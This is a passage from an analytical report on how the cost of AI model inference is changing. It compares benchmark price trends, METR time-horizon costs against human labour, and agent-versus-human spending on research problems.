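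Gundlach and colleagues give three reasons for their lower figure. They priced whole benchmark runs rather than tokens, had nearly ten times as many models per benchmark, and started in April 2024, after an early period when prices may have fallen unusually fast. The timing argument is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's finding that prices fell faster after January 2024.

In the six trends that Cottier and colleagues checked, token prices were a fair guide to the cost of a run. In the trend with the largest gap, token price fell 400-fold a year and run cost fell 200-fold. They left out reasoning models, which use many more tokens because they write out long working before they answer. Pricing whole runs probably matters more for these models.

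*How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) lowers Epoch AI's earlier estimate, saying that prices fall by a factor of very roughly 5 to 10 a year. It describes the 2025 study as less than ideal evidence, partly because developers may have tuned their models to the benchmarks. In its FrontierMath example, scoring about 27% took 43 million output tokens with o4-mini in April 2025 and about 5 million with GPT-5.2 in December. GPT-5.2's tokens cost more, so the total cost fell only about threefold, which is a rate of about fivefold over a full year.

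How fast prices fall also depends on the level of performance. In data from Gundlach and colleagues, the price of reaching the highest band of GPQA Diamond scores fell 31-fold a year, while the price of reaching the lowest band fell 1.7-fold. The first model to reach a new level of performance is often large and expensive, and developers can then cut the cost of that performance through distillation or with designs that use only part of the model for each token. Low scores were already cheap in 2024, so their price had less room to fall.

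*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) groups models by market tier instead of by score and finds a much slower decline. Prices halve every 1.10 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-tier ones. The two results are compatible if providers mostly use technical progress to offer better models at similar prices.

### Which kinds of model lowered the cost

Erol and colleagues found that the type of model with the lowest cost-of-pass depends on the task. They compared three classes of model, using ten models mostly from the second half of 2024 and early 2025. Lightweight models cost less than $1 per million tokens, large models are general-purpose, and reasoning models have extra training in working through problems. The table gives the best model in each class. As before, an expert handles any problem on which the expert is cheaper than the model.

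| Task | Lightweight | Large | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-digit addition | $0.00005 | $0.0007 | $0.0011 |
| Grade-school word problems (GSM8K) | $0.16 | $0.14 | $0.11 |
| Questions that test for social bias (BBQ) | $0.0074 | $0.0062 | $0.011 |
| GPQA Diamond | $18.58 | $10.43 | $8.07 |
| Competition mathematics (MATH-500) | $1.31 | $0.96 | $0.21 |
| AIME 2024 | $10.67 | $8.67 | $2.03 |

Every class of model can do two-digit addition, so the models with the cheapest tokens cost by far the least. On AIME, the cheap models fail so often that the expert has to do much of the work, so a reasoning model costs less overall even though its tokens are more expensive.

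Erol and colleagues also removed each class of model in turn and recalculated the lowest available cost. Without reasoning models, a correct AIME answer would have cost about five times as much. Large models made almost no difference to the cost on competition mathematics, but they lowered it by 45% on the bias questions and by 33% on GPQA Diamond, where reasoning models lowered it by 50%.

Between May 2024 and February 2025, the cost of a correct answer halved about every 2.6 months on MATH-500 and every 7.1 months on AIME. Those rates equal yearly falls of about 24-fold and 3-fold, but they apply only to the part of the cost above the fitted curve's lower limit. On the knowledge questions and basic arithmetic, the cost typically dropped sharply with the first few models and then leveled off. The measure includes expert fees, so it falls when models replace experts on some problems as well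 as when tokens get cheaper.

Common techniques for getting better results from an existing model did little to lower costs. Majority voting, in which a model answers the same question several times and the most frequent answer is used, saved nothing on any of the six tasks. Three votes triple the cost of an attempt, so the success rate would also have to triple to break even. That is impossible if the model is already right more than a third of the time, and if it is right less often, the most frequent answer will often be wrong.

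Self-refinement, in which the model criticizes and revises its own answer, saved 25% on GPQA Diamond and 7% on the bias questions, but nothing elsewhere. Having the model set a token budget before answering saved 67% on the grade-school problems and 50% on GPQA Diamond.

*How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (2026) gives a more recent comparison, between Claude Opus 5.5 and Flash, a cheaper and weaker model. Opus, asked once, solved 57 of 60 mathematics problems at about 10 cents each. Flash solved 50 with three votes at 14 cents, and 52 with a judging step at 18 cents, so the extra calls made it more expensive than Opus without matching its accuracy. Flash was the better buy on programming tasks, where it solved 99 of 100 at the first attempt for 1.3 cents each, less than half of what Opus cost.

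### The cost of the best performance

By contrast, Gundlach and colleagues found that the frontier cost, meaning the cost of running whichever model held the record, rose between 3-fold and 18-fold a year on their three benchmarks. They estimated those rates from only five to seven record holders on each benchmark, so the exact figures are very uncertain.

*When Agents Slow Down* (2026) gives a reason to expect record scores to become more expensive. It measured four agent systems on budgets from 100,000 to 100 million tokens, using Elo ratings, which express the odds of one player beating another. Drawing independent samples and keeping the best one gains 400 Elo points for every tenfold increase in budget, because the side with ten times as many samples will have the best one ten times out of eleven, which corresponds to a 400-point lead. The agents kept improving across the whole range,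 but at large budgets they gained no faster than independent sampling does, and eventually more slowly. If each 400-point gain takes at least ten times as many tokens, the price of a token has to fall at least tenfold to keep the total cost constant.

Some of the progress in benchmark scores comes from spending more. On GPQA Diamond, the odds of a correct answer from the best-value models rose about 3.7-fold a year, but only about 2-fold at constant cost. At these rates, a model that starts at 50% would reach 79% after a year, or 66% with cost held constant. Holding cost constant slowed progress less on AIME (about 15%) and SWE-bench Verified (about 20%). On AIME, a model costing $0.10 per run did about as well as a $1 model had done three months earlier.

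Gundlach and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, may have improved models' mathematics and coding without directly raising the cost of running them. But according to Epoch AI's summary of Ord's view, it helps mainly by teaching models to make good use of longer outputs, which every user has to pay for.

Ord also estimates that it takes about 10,000 times more training of this kind to match 100 times more inference. The estimate comes from OpenAI's launch charts for the o1 model, in which 100 times more inference raised AIME scores from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times more training raised them from about 33% to 66%. Epoch AI accepts much of this but points out that the charts have few data points and no numbers on the horizontal axis. It also expects the burden on users to be temporary, because any level of performance soon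 gets cheaper.

A model with a record score isn't always the cheapest one that can reach it. *cua-speedrun* (2026) uses 50 tasks to compare agents that operate a computer through its screen. On the OSWorld benchmark, Gemini 3.8 Flash matched the highest score for $0.11 per task, while GPT-6 Astra cost $0.71. On the newer OSWorld2, Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 59.9% for $2.91 per task, while Astra on its high setting cost $7.39. No open-weight model offered the best score for its price on either benchmark. In November 2025, Gundlach and colleagues found that open-weight models led at low and middling prices on GPQA Diamond, so the advantage of open-weight models may not extend to long agent tasks.

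### Cheaper work or new work

Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* gives two possible explanations for rising costs at the frontier. Models may be completing larger tasks, which would also cost more to give to a person. Or their cost may be rising relative to what a person would charge for the same task, which would eventually price them out of the market. Benchmark price records can't distinguish between these explanations unless they also include how long each task takes a person, as time-horizon data do.

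McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models mainly solve tasks that earlier models did not, and that they solve tasks more consistently. This suggests that much of the recent progress has been in extending what models can do. On three of the six benchmarks in their task-level analysis (FrontierMath, TerminalBench and a set of cybersecurity challenges), the newly solved tasks were mainly hard. Only HealthBench showed no clear gain in consistency.

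The uneven token savings that McFadyen and colleagues found could be an underestimate, because newer models take on harder tasks, which need more tokens. They therefore repeated the comparison using only tasks that every model could solve, and the overall pattern was the same. Their result doesn't contradict the large falls in fixed-score cost, because they compared only successive flagship models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and counted tokens instead of dollars.

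Newer models can also make use of larger budgets. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models stopped improving at smaller budgets than the newer ones. On the cybersecurity challenges, all ten models tested were still improving at 50 million tokens.

Another test compared spending a fixed budget on one long attempt with spending it on ten short ones. Ten short attempts raised the average score by 19 points on Humanity's Last Exam and by 28 on HealthBench, but only by 3 to 6 points on the mathematics and software benchmarks. The scoring again counted the best of the ten answers, which a buyer would have to identify. Newer models gained less from splitting the budget, and the three newest did worse on FrontierMath when it was split. For these models, one long attempt is probably the better purchase on hard mathematics.

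Even within computer security, the value of extra spending depends on the task. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) tested agents on attack and defense. On Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, success rose with the budget. On a test of defensive investigation, budgets above $0.80 per question brought no meaningful improvement, and Claude Opus 4.8 got the highest score at a lower cost than some rivals.

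### How much the bill varies

The cost of running the same agent on the same task can also vary widely. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, ran eight models four times on each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Some runs used up to 30 times as many tokens as other runs of the same task. On average, the most expensive of the four runs cost about twice as much as the cheapest.

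A twofold spread in cost among four runs implies that a single run is typically within about a third of the average. Over 500 tasks these errors mostly cancel out, so the average should be accurate to within about 2%. Run-to-run variation therefore has little effect on benchmark price records, though it is a large problem for any figure that comes from a single run.

The extra tokens did little to improve accuracy. When Bai and colleagues ranked the four runs of each task by cost, accuracy rose modestly from the cheapest run to the next and then leveled off. In the expensive runs, agents more often reopened and re-edited the same files. Agents also used more tokens on tasks they couldn't solve. On the 100 tasks that every model failed, GPT-5 used less than half a million more tokens than on the 230 that every model solved, while Kimi-K2 used about 2 million more. A model that gives up early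 on tasks it can't solve therefore has a cost advantage.

Human estimates of difficulty did not predict cost well. About 7% of the tasks that experts thought would take under 15 minutes used more tokens than the average task rated at over an hour. The models' forecasts of their own token use were also poor. They had a correlation of at most 0.39 with actual use and were consistently too low.

Costs also depend on how the user describes the task. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) varied the descriptions of tasks from the same benchmark. Replacing a full specification with a plain prose description raised token use by 30%, and did so on every task measured. Benchmark tasks often come with better descriptions than people write at work, so published costs may be somewhat lower than the costs of ordinary use.

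Faults in the test environment can also distort the cost per completed task. In the programming comparison between Opus and Flash, Opus at first solved only 93 of 100 tasks because the test environment lacked a standard numerical library. Adding the library raised its score to 99 without generating any new tokens, which cut its cost per completed task by 6%.

A harness can also raise scores just by making the agent work longer. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) considers this possibility for a harness that restarts Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, after it stops and reports. A fair test of a new harness should therefore compare it with the old one at equal spending.

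Reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model thinks before acting, has less predictable effects. In one *cua-speedrun* case, moving to high effort raised the cost by 72% and the score by 0.2 points. But low effort could also make an agent slower, because the agent needed more steps. For GPT-6 Astra, the best setting depended on the benchmark. On OSWorld, medium effort scored within 2 points of the maximum setting and cost 15% less. On OSWorld2, high effort scored 7.8 points more than medium.

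### List prices and production costs

Price records show what customers pay, which may differ from what the tokens cost to produce. In August 2026, OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80%, according to N47's company blog post *The AI price collapse has only just begun*. The cost of running an existing model is unlikely to have dropped fivefold overnight, so at least one of the two prices was probably far from the production cost. A price record would still show a fivefold improvement. Such cuts were rare in Gundlach and colleagues' data, where only one proprietary model's token price had changed.

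Some providers charge less than the production cost. Gundlach and colleagues excluded several models listed at a price of zero because these were probably promotions. Small discounts are harder to detect. Epoch AI found no clear evidence that shrinking profit margins explained the price falls in its 2025 study, but it had no direct data on costs.

Discounts can change which model looks best. In the mathematics comparison, Opus cost about 11 cents per correct answer, and Flash with three votes cost about 17 cents at peak rates. At half price, Flash cost about 9 cents, less than Opus, although neither model had changed.

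According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to late 2026, while its computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Each unit of computing power could therefore handle about 1.8 times as much agent work. Combined with the 49% yearly gain in chip performance per dollar, this suggests that the hardware cost of a given amount of agent work falls roughly 2.6-fold a year. The estimate is crude, because the two figures cover different periods and chips are only part of a provider's costs. If it is roughly right, cheaper production of the same tokens explains part of the 5- to 10-fold yearly fall in fixed-score cost, and smaller models, shorter answers and thinner margins explain the rest.

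## Time-horizon results converted into dollars

Time-horizon data include how long a person needs for each task and whether a model completed it, so they can show whether AI is getting more expensive relative to people. Multiplying the person's time by a wage gives the human cost, and multiplying the model's tokens by their list price gives the AI cost. Two analyses did this with METR's data and reached opposite conclusions. *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (Ord, December 2025) found moderate evidence that the best agents were costing more for each hour of human work they replaced. A 2026 reply found that the best agents cost about 3% of what a person would charge, and that this share wasn't rising.

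### How METR estimates a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues at METR (2025) developed the time-horizon measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. They timed people with relevant expertise on two existing sets of tasks, RE-Bench and HCAST, and on 66 new shorter ones. Most of the tasks involve software engineering, machine learning or computer security, and a program can grade the results.

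METR hires skilled professionals, with about five years of experience on average, to do each task as quickly as they can. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agent. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so a task that takes one person an hour and another four hours counts as a two-hour task. For tasks without reliable times, METR uses an expert's estimate or the time someone took while testing the task.

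The people METR times are new to the code they work on, as a freelancer would be. METR thinks someone who does similar work every day would probably take less time, so a human price calculated from its times is closer to a freelancer's bill than to the cost of an experienced employee. METR also counts work as a single task only if people couldn't easily split it up. A thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems would cost $120,000 at $120 an hour, but METR would treat them as a thousand one-hour tasks.

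The agent then makes its six attempts at each task, about 1,000 runs in all, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results. One way to write the curve is:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, and b controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon, h, is the task length at which p is one half. If b is 1, the agent succeeds on 80% of tasks a quarter as long as h and on 20% of tasks four times as long. Much of the dispute about cost arises because a single curve covers all the tasks, so a few extra successes on eight-hour tasks can raise the estimated horizon of an agent that usually fails beyond two hours.

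METR's spending on these runs doesn't show what it costs to reach the horizon. METR wants to know the best a model can do at any price, so it gives the agent enough tokens for its performance to level off. When Ord asked for the cost data, METR explained that it sometimes spends just enough to reach this plateau and sometimes many times more. Suppose one model levels off at $5 a task and another at $50, and METR lets both spend $100. The two bills could look alike, although the second model needed ten times as much to reach its plateau.

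### The latest horizons

METR has struggled to keep its tasks hard enough to measure new models. In January 2026, it moved to a larger set of tasks and re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models, and most of the new estimates fell within the old margins of error (METR, 2026). Weeks later, METR's *Progress Report* (2026) described the larger set as "now nearly saturated".

*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a time horizon of about 12 hours, up from about five hours for Opus 4.5, released two and a half months earlier. But the 95% confidence interval runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, so at $120 an hour, the job that Opus 4.6 completes half the time could be worth anywhere from about $640 to $7,900. The task set had only 19 software tasks longer than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least once and four reliably. In May 2026, METR added a warning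 that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

Because few hard tasks remain, the results also depend more on how the data are analyzed. METR (2026) reports that correcting one statistical mistake lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20% and had a smaller effect on older ones.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update METR published in November 2026, adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, according to The Information, as cited in Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026). The time horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months, which is about tenfold growth a year.

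The longer tasks extend the range of the measure but make the human price less certain. Faisal notes that most of the human times in the new set are estimates. Timing people on such long tasks is expensive. Having two people do each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours and cost $384,000 at $120 an hour, even if everyone succeeded.

### Ord's lines of constant hourly cost

Ord set out to measure the hourly cost of an agent, meaning the cost of doing a task at the agent's 50% horizon divided by the length of that horizon. The length is the time a human would need for the task, however long the agent takes. If horizons and the cost of reaching them both triple in a year, the hourly cost stays the same. If costs grow faster than horizons, the best agents become less competitive with people even as they become more capable.

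Ord had reason to suspect that costs were growing quickly. Over seven years, models had become about 4,000 times as large and had come to generate about 100,000 times as many tokens per task, though efficiency gains had offset some of the added cost.

METR published a chart with its GPT-5 results that plots time horizon against spending per task, with both axes on logarithmic scales. The line for people is nearly straight, since eight hours of an engineer's time cost about eight times as much as one. The agents' curves rise and then flatten.

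On this kind of chart, points with the same hourly cost lie on a straight line with a slope of 1, and lines for lower hourly costs are further to the left. For each agent, Ord drew the leftmost of these lines that touches the agent's curve. The agent's hourly cost is lowest where they touch, which Ord calls the sweet spot. Just before that point, spending 10% more extends the horizon by more than 10%, but after it, the same increase extends the horizon by less than 10%, so the hourly cost rises.

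Ord also marked a saturation point, where the slope has fallen to a tenth, so spending 10% more extends the horizon by only 1%. Ord acknowledges that a tenth is somewhat arbitrary, but it roughly matches where the curves appear to level off.

| Agent | Position on its curve | Cost per hour of human work |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Cheapest point | $0.40 |
| Grok 4 | Cheapest point | $0.40 |
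| Grok 4 | Start of the final plateau | $13 |
| GPT-5 | 45-minute horizon | $13 |
| GPT-5 | 2-hour horizon | $120 |
| o3 | Cheapest point | $40 |
| o3 | Full 1.5-hour horizon | $350 |
| Human engineer | Best rate | $120 |

For GPT-5, extending the time horizon from 45 minutes to two hours raises the budget per task from about $10 to $240. That is about 24 times the money for a horizon less than three times as long.

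Ord then compared the agents and found that those with longer horizons tended to have higher hourly costs, both at their cheapest points and at their saturation points. Ord concluded that METR's trend comes partly from unsustainable increases in spending, and that practical uses will fall further behind it over time. Ord likened this to Formula 1, where the cars show what is possible rather than what is practical.

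The evidence has some large gaps, most of which Ord points out. The chart covers only a few models. Some agents submit an answer only at the last available moment, which puts artificial jumps at the ends of their curves. Ord plotted hourly cost against horizon instead of against release date, so the chart doesn't directly show a change over time.

Prices are a more serious problem. METR seems to have estimated the costs of OpenAI's newer reasoning models from those of o1, an older and particularly expensive model. Ord suspects that the true costs could be several times lower, and warns against relying on the finding that these agents cost as much as people. If the costs were four times lower, o3 at its full horizon would cost about $88 an hour instead of $350. The upward trend would also be weaker, because it depends heavily on o3 and GPT-5. In a similar METR chart that uses token counts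 instead of dollars, longer horizons still go with more tokens, but the gap between OpenAI's models and the others is smaller.

The choice of tasks may also have affected the shapes of the curves. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyzed results from 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty for an AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty for the models barely increased between tasks that take humans about 2 minutes and tasks that take them about 30. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. An agent could make the first increase with little extra spending, so its hourly cost would fall until it reached the harder tasks and then start to rise. This could explain some of the difference Ord found between short-horizon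 and long-horizon agents.

### The cost of individual runs

The 2026 reply, which Ord commented on in draft, draws on METR's records of how many tokens each run used. Its author multiplied each run's tokens by the model's price per token, then divided the result by the human cost of the task. For each model, the author found the median of this ratio across successful runs on tasks between 0.79 and 1.29 times as long as the model's 50% horizon.

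For the leading models, the median ratio was roughly 3% and showed no upward trend as horizons grew from minutes to hours. Longer tasks didn't have higher ratios than shorter ones either. Among each model's successes, the ratio fell as tasks got longer, though probably because the few long tasks a model can do tend to be the cheap ones. These results fit AISI's estimate that token use grows no faster than task length.

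Even if the ratio of AI cost to human cost stays constant, the cost per task rises rapidly as time horizons lengthen. The next table applies a 3% ratio to the horizons above, with human labor at $120 an hour. The last column is illustrative, not measured, especially for GPT-6 Astra, because neither side of the dispute has data on week-long tasks.

| Model | 50% horizon | Human price | AI cost at 3% |
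|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2 hours 17 minutes | $274 | $8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | about 5 hours | $600 | $18 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | $1,440 | $43 |
| GPT-6 Astra | about 40 hours | $4,800 | $144 |

The cost of a run rises 18-fold in the last column, but the AI stays equally competitive because the cost of hiring a person rises by the same factor.

### Why the two methods disagree

The two methods give very different costs for the same model. In the run-level data, GPT-5's successful runs on tasks of one to two hours had a median cost of $1.29. Under Ord's method, GPT-5 needs a budget of more than $10 to reach a horizon in that range.

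The difference comes from how METR made its chart. METR ran each model once with a large token budget, then calculated what the horizon would have been at each lower spending limit by counting every run still unfinished at that limit as a failure. The chart therefore shows the most that could be spent on any one task, and Ord divided this limit by the horizon. But the horizon comes from a curve fitted to all the tasks, including some much longer than the horizon, and the limit has to be high enough to pay for those.

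Suppose an agent costs $4 for each hour a task would take a human, regardless of the task's length. A 90-minute task then costs $6 and a six-hour task costs $24. With a spending limit of $10 per task, the agent can't finish any six-hour tasks. Raising the limit to $24 lets it finish a few, which lifts the fitted horizon from, say, 60 minutes to 90. Dividing the $24 limit by the 1.5-hour horizon gives $16 an hour, four times the agent's actual rate, because it divides the cost of a six-hour task by the length of a 90-minute one.

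GPT-5's results follow this pattern. As the dollar limit rises, its time horizon grows from about 30 seconds to about 3.5 hours. Below $1, most of the growth comes from tasks that take a person less than 16 minutes. Above $10, the horizon grows from about two hours to about 3.5, mainly because of tasks that take a person 4 to 16 hours.

Ord's upward trend would survive if the method overstated every model's cost by the same factor. According to the reply, the factor varies from 9 to 64 relative to the median cost of successful runs. This sevenfold variation could easily create or hide a trend among a handful of models. The reply's author measured the error near the tops of the curves and suspects a similar but smaller one at Ord's cheapest points, but hasn't measured it there.

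The spending limit can still affect a buyer's costs, because a failed run may use all of it. If GPT-5's successes cost $1.29 each, half of all attempts fail, and every failure runs to a $10 limit, each completed task costs $11.29, which is close to what Ord's method implies. A buyer who set the limit at $3 would lose the successes that cost more than $3, but would pay much less for failures. Even $11.29 is only about 6% of the $180 a person would charge for 90 minutes.

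Ord's chart shows that extra spending extends the time horizon less and less, and that reaching METR's headline figure takes a large budget. It doesn't show that tasks at the horizon are getting more expensive relative to human labor, because it doesn't measure the cost of those tasks. The run-level data, which do measure that cost, show no such increase.

Benchmark records still give some support to Ord's broader concern. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of achieving record scores rose at least threefold a year on benchmarks whose questions stayed the same, so longer tasks can't explain the increase. The models that set these records may have started out so much cheaper than human labor that a few years of such growth made little practical difference.

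### Horizons under a spending cap

The reply also estimated how much slower progress would have been if companies had refused to pay more than a set fraction of the human price. It defines an affordable 50% time horizon as the longest task that a model has at least an even chance of completing within the cap. The calculation multiplies two fitted curves:

p(pass and affordable) = p(pass) × p(affordable, given a pass)

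If an agent passes 70% of one-hour tasks and 80% of those passing runs cost less than the cap, it completes 56% of one-hour tasks affordably. If it passes 55% of two-hour tasks and 85% of those passing runs cost less than the cap, it completes 47% of two-hour tasks affordably, so its affordable horizon is a little under two hours.

Without a cap, horizons have doubled about every three months since 2024. With caps of 1/4, 1/8 and 1/32 of the human price, the doubling time stayed between 3.0 and 3.3 months. At 80% reliability, it was between 2.8 and 3.1 months, estimated from fewer models.

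A cap can therefore shorten the horizon without slowing its growth. If a cap halves the horizon and the horizon doubles every three months, a company that keeps to the cap is about three months behind one that doesn't. These results suggest a short and fairly constant delay between when an ability first appears and when it becomes affordable, whereas Ord expected the delay to grow.

The tightest cap needs more caution because 1/32 of the human price, or 3.1%, is almost the same as the median cost of a successful run. For a typical model, about half of the successes near its horizon would cost too much, so it would have to pass nearly every task to complete half of them affordably. It passes that often only on much shorter tasks, where its cost ratio tends to be higher, so it may have no affordable horizon. This is probably why the strictest caps remove some models from the trend. The three-month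 doubling time at 1/32 describes the cheaper models, which are the ones a buyer on a tight budget would choose.

A ratio of 3% also leaves room to spend much more on each task, and the reply argues that any gain from doing so would come on top of the existing trend. Cotra suggests the money could go to planning and documentation. Agents are cheap and patient enough to do far more of both than a human team, which might let them divide a long project into pieces short enough to complete. But dividing up a six-month project precisely enough might itself take two months. If a person had to do that part, the project would cost at least a third of the human price, however cheap the agents were.

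### From 3% to a buyer's bill

The 3% figure covers only successful runs, so it isn't a cost per completed task. The table below shows how much the total cost depends on how failed attempts are handled. It assumes that half of all attempts succeed, as they do at the 50% horizon, and that a successful attempt costs 3% of the human price.

| What the buyer pays for | Cost per completed task, as a share of the human price |
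|---|---|
| Successful attempts only | 3% |
| Retries, with failures costing the same as successes | 6% |
| Retries, with failures costing five times as much | 18% |
| One attempt, then a person redoes each failed task | 53% |
| The same, plus checking each attempt for 10% of the human price | 63% |

Expensive failures seem uncommon. In the reply's analysis, including failed runs raised the median ratio for o1-preview, o1 and o3, whose failed runs are also expensive, but barely changed it for most other models. A few very expensive runs can have little effect on the median, but a buyer still has to pay for them.

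The rows with a human fallback are more realistic for many buyers, because GPT-5 failed every time on about a third of the tasks near its horizon. Paying people to redo failed tasks makes up most of the cost in those rows. Raising the success rate from 50% to 60% would save 10% of the human price, more than three times what free tokens would save.

The AI's side of the ratio also depends on a rough assumption about prices. METR's public data give only a total token count for most runs, so the reply prices every token at the average of the model's input and output rates. This can greatly overstate the cost if the total counts tokens again each time the model rereads them. In the earlier example of a 100-step run on Claude Fable 5.2, the bill with caching was $5.80. At the average rate of $24 per million tokens, the 210,000-token record alone would cost about $5, but including all the rereading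 would bring the cost to over $260. The reply's author checked the method against a few runs for which METR had recorded exact costs and found it reasonable.

Some of the prices are also doubtful. They come from OpenRouter, which resells access to many models and listed Claude 3.5 Sonnet at twice Anthropic's direct price. That would double the model's cost ratio. For o1-preview, the author used o1's price instead. Differences between the harnesses METR used for different models also add noise, but they would have to change costs several-fold to produce or hide a clear trend.

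Any error in METR's human completion times changes the ratio of AI cost to human cost by the same factor. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculates the horizons while allowing for uncertainty in those times. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The same error in the human cost would put a 3% ratio anywhere between about 1.3% and 7%. Accounting for people's failed attempts raises the horizons by 28% to 47%, and the same increase in human cost would lower a 3% ratio to between 2% and 2.3%.

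The doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so the rate of progress is better established than the exact price advantage at any one time. One untested possibility is that METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest people, which would make those tasks look too short and could make the doubling time wrong too.

None of these corrections would by itself bring a 3% ratio close to 100%. Changing how the results are graded could have a larger effect. METR found in follow-up work that agents do substantially worse when someone judges the whole result instead of relying on automatic tests. If half of the runs that pass the tests are unusable, the token cost of a usable result doubles to 6% of the human price. That is still cheap, but a person also has to check which results are usable.

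### Work without automatic grading

METR's November update tries to measure work of this kind. In one new task, models designed AI evaluations, which METR's researchers scored. The researchers found none of the designs useful, Newsroom America reports, so there is no finite cost per useful evaluation to compare with a person's. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But Faisal reports that Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar" on the design task, where every model had been clearly below it a year earlier.

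The gap also appears in ordinary work at AI companies. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses figures that OpenAI and Google have published about their own staff's tasks. Faisal reports Naam's time horizons for this work, at an 80% success rate, as about 9 minutes at Google and, after an adjustment, 16 minutes at OpenAI. METR-based estimates for the same models are 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI.

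Those longer horizons are extrapolated from the models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, and METR did not measure them directly. Naam also discusses the objection that some of the companies' tasks may be impossible, which would make the models look worse than they are. But OpenAI reported that its models do worse on tasks from its employees than on METR's original ones, so the gap is probably real, though its exact size is uncertain.

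Shorter horizons on real work make the cost of checking much more important. A person who charges $120 an hour would charge $30 for a 15-minute task. Tokens at 3% of that price cost 90 cents, and a five-minute check costs $10. With an 80% success rate, each completed task costs about $13.60, or 45% of the human price. Halving the price of tokens would save 56 cents per completed task.

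## Agents and people given the same budget on a research problem

Measuring an expenditure horizon requires plotting scores against spending for agents and people on the same problem. RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks that METR released in 2024, was an early source of such curves and also plotted scores against time. Agents scored higher than people at small budgets but lower at large ones. METR sees the same pattern in PaperBench, a 2025 test of replicating research papers. Neither benchmark rated agents by the budget at which people overtook them, and RE-Bench's spending curves left out the cost of computing power for experiments.

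### Why agents start fast and then stall

Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, turned the comparison with apple-picking into an equation that produces this pattern. Each possible improvement is an apple. People can reach every apple on the tree, while an agent can reach only a share λ of them, near the ground, but finds those more cheaply. With x_H and x_A as the dollars spent on people and agents, and r_H and r_A as the rates at which each finds unpicked apples:

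apples remaining = λ × e^(−r_H·x_H − r_A·x_A) + (1 − λ) × e^(−r_H·x_H)

The first term counts the low apples, which both pick, and the second counts the high ones, which only people pick.

Suppose the agent can reach 30% of the apples and finds one per $1,000 spent, while people find one per $10,000.

| Spending | Share of apples picked |
|---|---|
| $3,000 on the agent | 29% |
| $3,000 on people | 26% |
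| $6,000 on the agent | 30% |
| $6,000 on people | 45% |
| $3,000 on the agent, then $3,000 on people | 47% |
| $1,350 on the agent, then $4,650 on people | 51% |

With a budget of $3,000, the agent scores slightly higher than people. People catch up at about $3,400, which is the agent's expenditure horizon. A second $3,000 raises the agent's score by only about one point, compared with 19 points for people.

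The last row shows the best way to spend $6,000. In this model, the best time to switch from the agent to people is after spending (1/r_A) × ln[λ(r_A − r_H) / ((1 − λ)r_H)] on the agent.

Cheaper tokens barely change the horizon in this model. If the agent picked ten times as fast per dollar as it does now, the horizon would rise only from about $3,400 to $3,600. Extending the agent's reach from 30% to 40% of the tree would raise the horizon to about $5,100.

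An agent's result also depends on whether people or another agent worked on the problem first. People use up easy and hard improvements at the same rate, so an agent that starts after them finds fewer improvements but the same mix, and its horizon stays the same. An earlier agent uses up only the easy ones, so the next agent looks worse.

Some of the evidence Cunningham and Shetty collected is consistent with this. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had an agent work for about two days on speeding up the training of a small language model. It tried around 700 changes and kept about 20, which together cut training time by roughly 11%. Karpathy had missed these improvements when working by hand, but most of them adjusted existing settings. On AlgoTune, a benchmark for making numerical programs faster, an agent got one of the largest speedups, 142-fold, by replacing plain Python with calls to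 a standard library.

The model is hard to test, though, because it defines a low apple as whatever an agent can find, so no one can use it to predict how much of a problem is within an agent's reach. Cunningham and Shetty estimate the reach of agents in March 2026 as equivalent to about a week of professional labor in one passage and about a month in another, based on what they call a very loose reading of the evidence. They also assume that people search at random and that finding one improvement never leads to another, assumptions that don't seem to fit research well.

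### The NanoGPT speedrun

To get a proper figure, METR needed a problem that people had already worked hard on and left a record of, so it chose the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. The model has 124 million parameters, about as many as the smallest version of GPT-2 from 2019. Contestants must use eight Nvidia H100 chips and reach a set error level on held-out text, but can change nearly everything else about the training.

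Between May 2024 and April 2026, contestants set 82 records and cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under 90 seconds. Some of their ideas spread beyond the contest. The developers of Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, two large Chinese models, adopted the Muon optimizer, a method for updating a model's weights that came from the third record.

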